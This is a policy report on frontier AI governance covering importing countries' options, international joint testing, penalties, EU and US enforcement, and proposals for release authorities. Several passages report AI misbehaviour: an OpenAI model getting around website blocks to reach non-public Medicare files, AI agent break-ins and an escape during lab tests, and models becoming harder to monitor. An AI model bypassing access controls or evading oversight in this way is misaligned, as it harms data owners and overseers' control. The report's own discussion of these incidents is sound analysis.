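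Unlike the American order, a Chinese ban would leave foreign users with the model they had, because they would already have downloaded the weights. But they would get no newer versions, and their defences would fall behind as attackers' models improved.

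## What countries without a frontier developer can do

A country that imports its frontier models has little say in how developers train them. It still has some leverage as a customer, as the regulator of its own banks and power grids, and as a market that developers want to sell to. It can also test models itself or share the testing with other governments.

### Leverage over buyers, users and sellers

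Conditions on public procurement are the quickest option because they need no new law. A health ministry buying an AI service could require the supplier to hand over test results, report any incident involving the ministry's data, and give notice before it withdraws the model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, because customers who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no remedy under their contracts. But procurement rules apply only to the buyer's own contract, so a criminal can still attack the ministry using the same model under someone else's contract.

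Duties on firms that run critical services cover more of the danger because they apply regardless of where the attacker's model came from. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act already requires owners of designated critical computer systems to report serious incidents within two hours. The law firm Clayton Utz reports in its commentary *From Principles to Power Points* that Australia's financial regulator, APRA, has set AI-specific expectations for boards and accountable executives. A regulator could use the same approach to ask each bank which models it depends on and how it would manage without them.

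Monitoring by the operator is also worth the money at present. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British finding from March 2026 that attacks run by AI models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. They add that any organisation can learn to contain AI agents on its own network without owning a frontier model.

Market-access rules impose duties on developers as a condition of selling in the country. How well they work depends on how much a developer would lose by leaving. India has over 1.4 billion people, and OpenAI's chief executive has called it the company's second-largest market, so it could demand a lot. Singapore, with about 6 million people, would run a greater risk of getting new models late or not at all. Market-access rules also don't prevent people from downloading open-weight models.

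The same open models give importing countries a fallback if they lose access to closed ones. Training a frontier model is out of reach for nearly all of them, because Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in cost at a factor of two to three and a half each year. Running one is much cheaper. Kimi K3, the Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a common way of compressing models, it would occupy:

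2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, so two such servers could hold the model. A ministry or a large bank could afford that. An emergency plan could therefore name a downloaded model for defenders to switch to and the staff who would run it, although this model would be weaker than the one it replaced.

### Australia

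In September 2025, The Strategist warned that nobody in Australia was responsible for general-purpose AI. It proposed that the government build its own capacity to evaluate models, put legal duties on developers, and widen the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which covered AI infrastructure only if it served the government or other critical infrastructure.

The National AI Plan, published three months later, did little to resolve this. Its safety chapter, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, left each regulator responsible for AI harms "within their respective policy and regulatory domains" and gave the AI Safety Institute an advisory role.

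The institute's four-year budget is just under A$30 million, compared with the roughly A$460 million that Britain allocated, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, the institute's annual budget of about A$7.4 million would pay for about 30 people, with nothing left for computers. The institute's head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on immediate harms to marginalised Australians as well as frontier risks, which will leave less money for each. Under questioning in the Senate, the minister, Tim Ayres, defended the institute's capability and said it would have features comparable to its peers (AAP's *AI on a budget*).

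By July 2026 the institute had started testing frontier systems, begun alignment research with the national science agency (CSIRO), and finished a project on the risks of many AI agents interacting, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The priorities were a digital duty of care, privacy, workplace safety, consumer law and automated decisions in federal agencies, and none concerned dangerous capabilities. The same month, the government announced national AI standards that mostly deal with the power, water and location of large data centres, and expected to legislate them early in 2027 (Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*).

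An incident with an American model then exposed the gap. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks on June 18, 2026, and reached non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Ministers said that the model obtained no personal details and that the data was aggregated and has since become public. The government commissioned a review in September, after OpenAI had reported the incident and at least ten weeks after it happened.

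On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a law for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. They would have to:

- maintain security controls during development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- keep up with standards as the technology changes

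A new regulator would enforce these duties and work with the institute. This is a large change in eleven months. In December 2025, the government shelved its ten proposed guardrails, and with them third-party assessment of AI systems (Region (2025)). The Medicare incident was probably a major reason for the reversal, although Britain was also seeking new powers that autumn.

If Parliament passes the law, Australia will have a body responsible for the risk, but according to EconoTimes, the government has set no date for introducing the law. The government also defines the companies covered only as developers of the most technologically advanced models, so it is unclear whether the law would cover the developer of a small biological model or a foreign open-weight developer.

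The incident also shows why importing countries need to exchange reports. California's developers report to California, and developers following Europe's code report to the AI Office, even when the affected computer is in Canberra. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) describes a duty to notify the Australian government directly, which would solve this for Australia. A country too small to impose such a duty would need the AI Office or another authority to agree to pass on warnings.

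### Singapore

Singapore has concentrated on testing tools and international work. In 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre had started two years earlier with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general. It cannot require developers to submit models.

The best-known tool is Moonshot, free software that runs many standard tests on a language model and reports the scores. The official guide of the International Network, described below, suggests Moonshot and its British equivalent, Inspect, to evaluators. Singapore's media and technology regulator has also published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. In a 2025 pilot, the AI Verify Foundation, which the regulator set up, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

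These tools help a bank check whether its chatbot invents facts or leaks customer data, but they were not designed to test whether a model can write exploits or help make a pathogen. Testing for those abilities requires early access to the model, often without its safeguards, and Singapore has to ask developers for that access. On June 12, 2026, the day the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft on testing frontier models and exchanging best practices. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) links the agreement to concern about Mythos Preview. Memoranda of this kind rarely give either side enforceable rights.

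Clingendael considers Singapore a model for developing a well-rounded strategy with limited resources, because it picks niches where it can keep an advantage. Testing methods are a sensible niche for a small state, since other governments adopt good methods whoever wrote them. But influence over methods has not given Singapore control over which models arrive or when.

### India

India's electronics and IT ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. The committee that drafted them listed malicious use, loss of control and threats to national security among the risks of AI, but concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now. It relied instead on existing laws, such as those on information technology and data protection, and on voluntary industry commitments.

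The guidelines proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries, with a committee of experts to advise it. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government had announced that January, would test systems and do research. The guidelines also proposed a national database of AI incidents, where companies could report without fear of penalties. Voluntary reporting might produce more reports of near misses than a mandatory scheme would, but a company with an embarrassing incident could choose not to report it.

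The institute is a hub that gives projects to universities and other partners, so it has less of a permanent testing staff than Britain's. Its money comes from the part of the government's AI programme called "Safe and Trusted AI". In 2024 the cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees for the programme, of which this part received 20.46 crore, then about US$2.5 million:

20.46 / 10,372 ≈ 0.2%

Most of the projects it had chosen by late 2025 dealt with deepfakes, bias and privacy. One was a tool for attacking language models to find their weaknesses, but none tested whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

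India's strongest relevant power belongs to its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In. Since 2022 the agency has required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. An Indian hospital would therefore have to report a break-in by an AI agent. The rule doesn't require the agent's developer to disclose a dangerous capability, though India has the best prospect of the three countries of imposing such a duty.

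| | Australia | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's form | Branch of the industry department | University centre | Hub with partner institutions |
| Published budget | Just under A$30 million over four years | S$50 million for the host centre, from 2022 | 20.46 crore rupees for all safe and trusted AI work |
| Institute's power to require a test | None; a law is planned | None | None |
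| Main duty on users of AI | Sector rules, such as APRA's for banks | Two-hour reports from critical systems | Six-hour reports of cyber incidents |
| Main results | Has begun testing frontier systems | Moonshot, a starter kit and joint tests | Research projects and proposed institutions |

### The International Network

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed its mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). The new name drops the word "safety", as the United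 States did when it renamed its own institute.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests. In the 2024 pilot, members tested the same model on both Moonshot and Inspect and compared their approaches. The published lessons focused on methods, not the model. That was a reasonable place to start, because two institutes that prompt or grade a model differently can get different scores and wrongly conclude that the model has changed.

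The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other participants, which did not include the United States. The participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili and Telugu. AI graders and human reviewers disagreed in some cases, but the results showed that how well the safeguards held up depended on the language and the type of harm. For an importing country this is the network's most valuable finding, since a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in a language its developer hardly tested.

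In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members again mainly wanted to learn how to test. Australia took part in the second and third exercises before it had an institute, using CSIRO researchers for the language tests, so a country can take part without spending much.

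In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide explains how to choose a test, bring out a model's full ability and check automated grades against human judgement. It would help a new institute avoid basic mistakes, such as using a test on which models already score near the maximum.

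The guide excludes most of what matters for dual-use capabilities, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could use it to measure how much a model knows about viruses but would have no agreed way to decide whether the score is alarming. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members intend to work on agents next.

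The same UK AISI article summarises two papers by members that are relevant to smaller institutes. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to first decide which result would change a decision, and to run cheap tests before expensive ones. Canada's institute recommends openness about methods, but would withhold jailbreaks and sensitive material on weapons and cyberattacks. Withholding these is responsible, but it means even a friendly institute will keep back some of the evidence an importing country most wants.

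### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China offers importing countries a different forum. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and ten African countries. At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 31 (Fudan University, 2026).

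China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It is meant to promote international cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". It also aims to widen access to AI technology and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

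The members have therefore committed to an institution and some broad aims. Neither account mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or restrict dangerous capabilities. The organisation could still become useful, because many of its members are likely to run Chinese open-weight models and have no institute that could examine them. A good early sign would be if Chinese developers agreed to share test results with members before publishing a model's weights.

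### Foreign tests or local ones

The main arguments for relying on other countries' evaluations are that it saves money and avoids duplicated work. A model's ability to write exploits is the same in Canberra as in London, and few people can measure it well. Some results are published quickly. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after its developer announced the model and four days before the weights were due for release. Any government could use the assessment for free to warn its hospitals and banks.

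Computing costs are a weaker argument against local testing than they seem. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt at the British simulated attack cost about £65 with the best public model of early 2026. Three hundred failures, enough to rule out a success rate above about 1%, would cost:

300 × £65 = £19,500

Newer models may cost more to run, but even Australia's institute could afford to run them. Specialists, realistic test networks and early access to models are much harder to get.

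One reason to build local testing capacity is that foreign institutes don't publish all their results. The US centre has released detailed findings on Chinese models but little about its many tests of American ones. Even if its reports are accurate, they may give an importing country a one-sided picture of the available models. A foreign institute also has no particular reason to test a model in Telugu, or against the control software of an old Australian power station.

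Countries can also lose access to foreign test results. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that neither company would give Britain's institute its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Countries that had counted on British results would have lost their source.

However, this episode is also evidence against local capacity as a solution. If a developer can refuse access to the oldest institute, which is also one of the best funded, it can more easily refuse a smaller one in Canberra or Singapore. An institute needs either a legal right to access the model or a government that developers don't want to offend. Australia's proposed duty to allow independent evaluation would help its testers more than a larger budget would.

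Mutual recognition would let countries divide the work of testing, with each accepting tests done by approved bodies in the others. Australia, India and Singapore already belong to the Common Criteria arrangement for the security of IT products, whose members audit one another's certification schemes. Mutual recognition for AI models would require evidence that is comparable and open to review, and Qiao and colleagues want governments to coordinate their evaluations to produce it.

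This arrangement would be difficult to copy for frontier model certificates. A developer can change a model after the test, nobody can audit a secret benchmark from abroad, and the International Network has no common pass mark. A more modest version seems feasible now, in which governments recognise each other's measurements but make their own judgements. Australia might accept a British finding that a model took over a simulated network in six of ten attempts, then decide for itself whether its hospitals could withstand such an attack.

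To make that judgement, a government needs a few people who can tell a good test from a poor one, rerun part of a test, and add tests for local languages and systems. Australia, Singapore and India can afford this, and regional groups of poorer countries probably can too if they pool their money, as Woodward and Rogoyski suggest. Kenya's membership of the International Network shows that less wealthy countries can also do this work.

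## Penalties and the power to stop a release

Several governments can now penalize developers for breaking the rules, but few have a clear legal power to stop the release of a model. The table shows how authorities could respond to four kinds of failure under rules in force or passed as of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | A model does badly in a test | The developer refuses a government test | The developer hides a reportable incident | The developer breaks its own safety policy |
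|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Commission can demand safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fine | Fine | Fine if the conduct also breaches the AI Act |
| California | No power to intervene | The state has no test | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| New York, from 2027 | No power to intervene | The state has no test | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Same |
| China | Officials can keep a public service from launching | Same, and they can suspend a running service | Penalties under cybersecurity law | No specific penalty |
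| South Korea | Ministry can order a developer to correct or stop a breach of its safety duties | The ministry has no compulsory test | Same order, if the developer breached its duty to monitor incidents | No specific penalty |
| US federal government | Emergency export controls, on disputed legal grounds | No penalty | Trade Commission can act if the company misled consumers | Same |
| UK | AISI can publish the result | No penalty | No AI-specific penalty | No AI-specific penalty |

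### What the fines amount to

Take a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million, or 11 days of revenue

The largest single penalty in California is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of this company's revenue. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), or about half a minute of revenue. The Korean ministry can fine a developer that ignores an order to correct a breach of its safety duties, but it has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

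California's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and the state attorney general has to sue to impose them. The penalty applies to each violation, so a developer that hid several incidents could owe several million dollars. That is far less than a delayed launch would cost a leading company. A lawsuit would probably harm the company's reputation more than its finances.

SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable, but the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose model crossed one of its own thresholds could therefore raise the threshold and release the model without breaking the law. The law would still penalise the company for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

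New York came closer to creating a power to stop a release. The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments dropped this ban and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Chinese regulators can order a company to correct a violation, and can suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked. These are the most direct powers in the table, but they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China.

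### The EU's powers, step by step

The European Commission can first ask a developer for documents. Article 91 of the AI Act requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model itself.

The third step includes the power to stop a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also ask the developer to comply with its duties, or to add safeguards if a test has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" to give the company a chance to fix the problem voluntarily.

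Fines make these requests binding. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the higher figure is €15 million, so a start-up could face a larger fine relative to its turnover than a large company. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the full list of offences, including giving misleading information and denying the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate.

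The Commission can't switch off a model that runs on American servers. It relies on the developer wanting to avoid fines and keep selling in Europe, which is a strong incentive for OpenAI or Anthropic but a weak one for a company with no European business.

Developers have better legal protection under the EU's AI Act than Anthropic had when the US Commerce Department shut down its models in June. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act and has unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* notes that the Act also borrows procedural rights from EU product-safety law. Under those rules, an authority must give its reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can act first in an emergency.

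Draft procedural rules would restrict these rights somewhat. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that companies could see the case file only through outside advisers. This would protect other companies' secrets, but it could keep the evidence from the engineers best able to find a mistake in it. The Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, but six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

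### Four months of enforcement

By early December 2026, the European Commission had sent requests for information but had not fined any developer or withdrawn any model. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the first requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in August. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

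The first hard case was the summer's break-ins by AI agents. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

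On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as the open question in the case. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits it.

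Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents might show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument seems stronger if the company already sells the model, or a closely related model, in Europe than if it has never offered the model to anyone, because developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. If the companies prevail, the EU's strongest powers will not cover the setting in which the worst known accidents of 2026 occurred.

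The AI Office's ability to detect violations is also limited. According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office.

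After four months, it is too early to call the Commission timid, because a fine that ignored the companies' defence could be overturned in court. Three European organisations nevertheless urge EU leaders, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also want the EU to verify what developers tell it about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Verification is probably the more urgent request, because an office can't make much use of a power to withdraw dangerous models if it can't identify them.

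### What US federal agencies can do

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so agencies use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Commerce Department used export controls in June. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, opened an inquiry that summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

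The FTC's main power covers "unfair or deceptive" business practices. This works well against a company that promised safeguards it didn't have or ignored its published safety policy, but badly against one that builds a dangerous model and describes it honestly. Enforcement based only on deception could also discourage detailed safety policies, because a company that promises less has fewer promises it can be penalized for breaking.

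The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It negotiates or imposes an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. One such order, in 2021, required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But that case was about how the company had obtained its data, and nobody has established that the FTC could order the deletion of a model because it is too good at hacking.

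### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the United States, only California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI penalties that are in force or about to be, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on the same date. Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to displace such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

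Members of Congress drafted two further overrides in 2026, but SB 53 was still in force in mid-November. Pending bills, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July, will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. An override without new federal duties now looks unlikely.

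It is more plausible that states would give up their laws in exchange for a stronger federal one. The September Senate draft combined an override of state laws with a federal power to block unsafe models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes that Congress adopt the common parts of the state laws, add mandatory federal testing and then preempt state rules on the same risks. National rules make sense for models that companies sell everywhere. But under OpenAI's proposal, companies would report critical incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, that would exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed seven weeks after it published the proposal. After preemption, states could no longer require such a report themselves.

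### Who would decide, and on what evidence

Several proposals would replace improvised federal action with a permanent procedure. All of them include more testing, but only some would let anyone outside the company stop a release.

| Proposal | Who decides about release | Evidence | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Developer | Compulsory evaluation by CAISI | Recommended safeguards and public disclosure |
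| Rasser, July 2026 | New agency created by statute | Standardised security review | Emergency remedies in proportion to the problem |
| Microsoft, December 2026 | Government, under powers set in advance | Compulsory government tests, with company and independent tests | Gradually stricter conditions, up to limits on computing power |
| Belfield, September 2024 | Regulator | Independent tests, and possibly a safety case before training | More tests, more safeguards or refusal |
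| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Congress | A list of forbidden traits | Prohibition |

OpenAI wants CAISI, the federal testing centre since renamed CAISSI, to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the centre has the staff. The centre would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Publication would expose a company that ignored a clear warning, but a company convinced its model was safe could still release it.

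Microsoft goes further, although it also develops models. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It proposes that legislators authorise a series of measures in advance, starting with requests for information and extra tests and ending with restricted access to computing power or stronger public control. An agency with these powers would have options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, which were roughly the two choices Commerce had in June.

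Rasser makes the same complaint about June and proposes a security review agency with its own emergency powers. The agency would apply one process to every leading developer, and allied countries could eventually recognise its findings. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that release should be blocked or reversed when a model fails to meet safety standards.

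Wang, who works for a company and promotes his own method for controlling AI agents, accepts strong checks on the release of frontier models but wants the organisation using a model to make the final decision on each important action. A bank, for example, knows its contracts and customers better than the developer does. This is a useful limit on what a release authority should decide. The authority can judge whether a model is safe enough to offer, but it has no particular insight into whether a bank should let an agent approve a loan.

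The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A fixed list is hard for officials to abuse, but it has to be accurate. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the list would make some existing AI systems illegal. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that improves itself without limit. Microsoft wants graduated limits on autonomous AI research, and OpenAI wants the government to measure it, so compromise may be easiest in this area.

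### Delay and the burden of proof

A slow review would keep useful models from hospitals, programmers and security teams. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considered the burden small because only a few companies train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Releases have since become more frequent. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and versions 5.1 and 5.2 by November. Three 30-day reviews would have taken 90 of those roughly 150 days if none overlapped with development.

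OpenAI proposes two remedies for this. Clear thresholds would determine when a new version needs another evaluation, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the government missed a legal deadline. The thresholds are sensible. The deadline would also press officials to work faster, but an underfunded centre might then let the most difficult cases through because they take longest to test.

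US drug regulation, one of the systems Belfield compares with AI oversight, lets some steps proceed by default and blocks others until they are approved. A company may start a clinical trial 30 days after submitting its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration orders a hold. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's approval. The agency aims to decide on a standard application in about ten months, but if it misses that target, the company must still wait. OpenAI's proposal resembles the rule for trials, but without the power to order a hold. Adding a short, renewable hold for specific evidence of danger would preserve most of the proposal's speed.

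The choice of default matters because the evidence is often inconclusive. Belfield suggests that developers submit a safety case before training to show that the risk is acceptable, as nuclear plant operators do before building and running a reactor. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission needs a substantiated concern before it can demand extra safeguards on the basis of a test. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report judged the risk low but the proof inadequate. A model with that result might pass if the regulator had to prove danger but fail if the developer had to prove safety.

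Nuclear engineers can support a safety case with decades of operating records and well-understood physics, but AI developers have no comparable record, so a strict demand for proof could block every new frontier model. A reasonable compromise would match the requirement to the danger. For a capability that testers can measure fairly directly, such as writing exploits, the regulator could set a threshold and require proof that the safeguards work for any model that exceeds it. For a model's hidden aims, which nobody can yet measure reliably, access for outside assessors and limits on internal use are more realistic than a pass mark.

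### Capture, political pressure and secrecy

Large companies could come to dominate an agency that depends on their expertise. Microsoft wants governments to build on existing industry practice and involve industry experts from the start, but to make the final decisions themselves. Regulators will need this help, but rules based on the practices of today's leading companies may suit only those companies. Compulsory tests also cost new companies proportionally more than established ones.

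Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, since the June shutdown followed one company's private claims about another's model. An agency with published procedures would at least have had to check those claims. This is a persuasive criticism of the June shutdown, but it doesn't show that a new agency would stay independent. Funding the agency from general taxes, limiting staff moves between it and the companies, and having outsiders check its tests would all help. A high threshold would also spare small developers, since Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten of the biggest companies.

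Political abuse is harder to prevent. A president who dislikes a company could press the agency to fail its model, and the White House's request for informal reports from CAISSI suggests this worry is realistic. But officials can already act against a developer without a licensing law, as they did in June. A statute could limit them to listed dangers and guarantee a quick hearing before a judge. The courts are the most important safeguard because a president usually chooses an agency's leaders but can't dismiss a federal judge for ruling against the government.

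Such a hearing works only if the company can see the evidence. Some of it will be classified, and publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Courts can handle this by letting cleared lawyers and technical experts examine the secret parts, much as the EU's draft rules would give outside advisers access to the file. The public could still learn which danger the agency was worried about and what it decided. OpenAI's proposal that developers publish the findings and their response is better for informing the public than the White House's unpublished framework.

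### Open models and competitors abroad

A release authority could be most useful for open-weight models, because no order can recall weights once they are published. These models are also the ones it could harm most, since nobody could lawfully publish weights if a licence required the developer to check every user's identity or to be able to shut the model down. Microsoft's proposals for identity checks and an external "safety brake" suit hosted services and particular high-risk systems, but legislators would have to avoid applying them to all AI systems.

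The burden would be much lighter if the authority reviewed only open models that surpass all earlier models, open or closed, in a dangerous capability. Most open models trail the best closed ones by months, so testers would already know what a model at that level can do. They could clear a typical open release quickly and hold only the rare model that is more capable in a dangerous area. A small developer might still struggle to pay for the tests, which is a good reason for the government to pay for them.

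Developers could also move abroad, or lose ground to rivals in countries with weaker rules. Moving achieves little if the rules apply to everyone who sells in the market, as the EU's do. Belfield would add a stronger incentive by making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. He thinks governments could control the chip industry more easily than nuclear materials, because many steps in the industry have only one to three suppliers. He admits his plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training across many sites, reduced the need for concentrated computing power.

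Foreign rivals that don't need a country's market or chips limit what any national scheme can do. An American licensing law would not have stopped the release of China's Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest closed models at cyber work, so if a regulator briefly delayed one of those models, others could not immediately get the same capability elsewhere. Foreign competition is a much stronger argument against a long pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose, because other countries would have time to catch up. A pause would need an international agreement. The EU renewed its push for one after the American midterm elections, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said it will take time.
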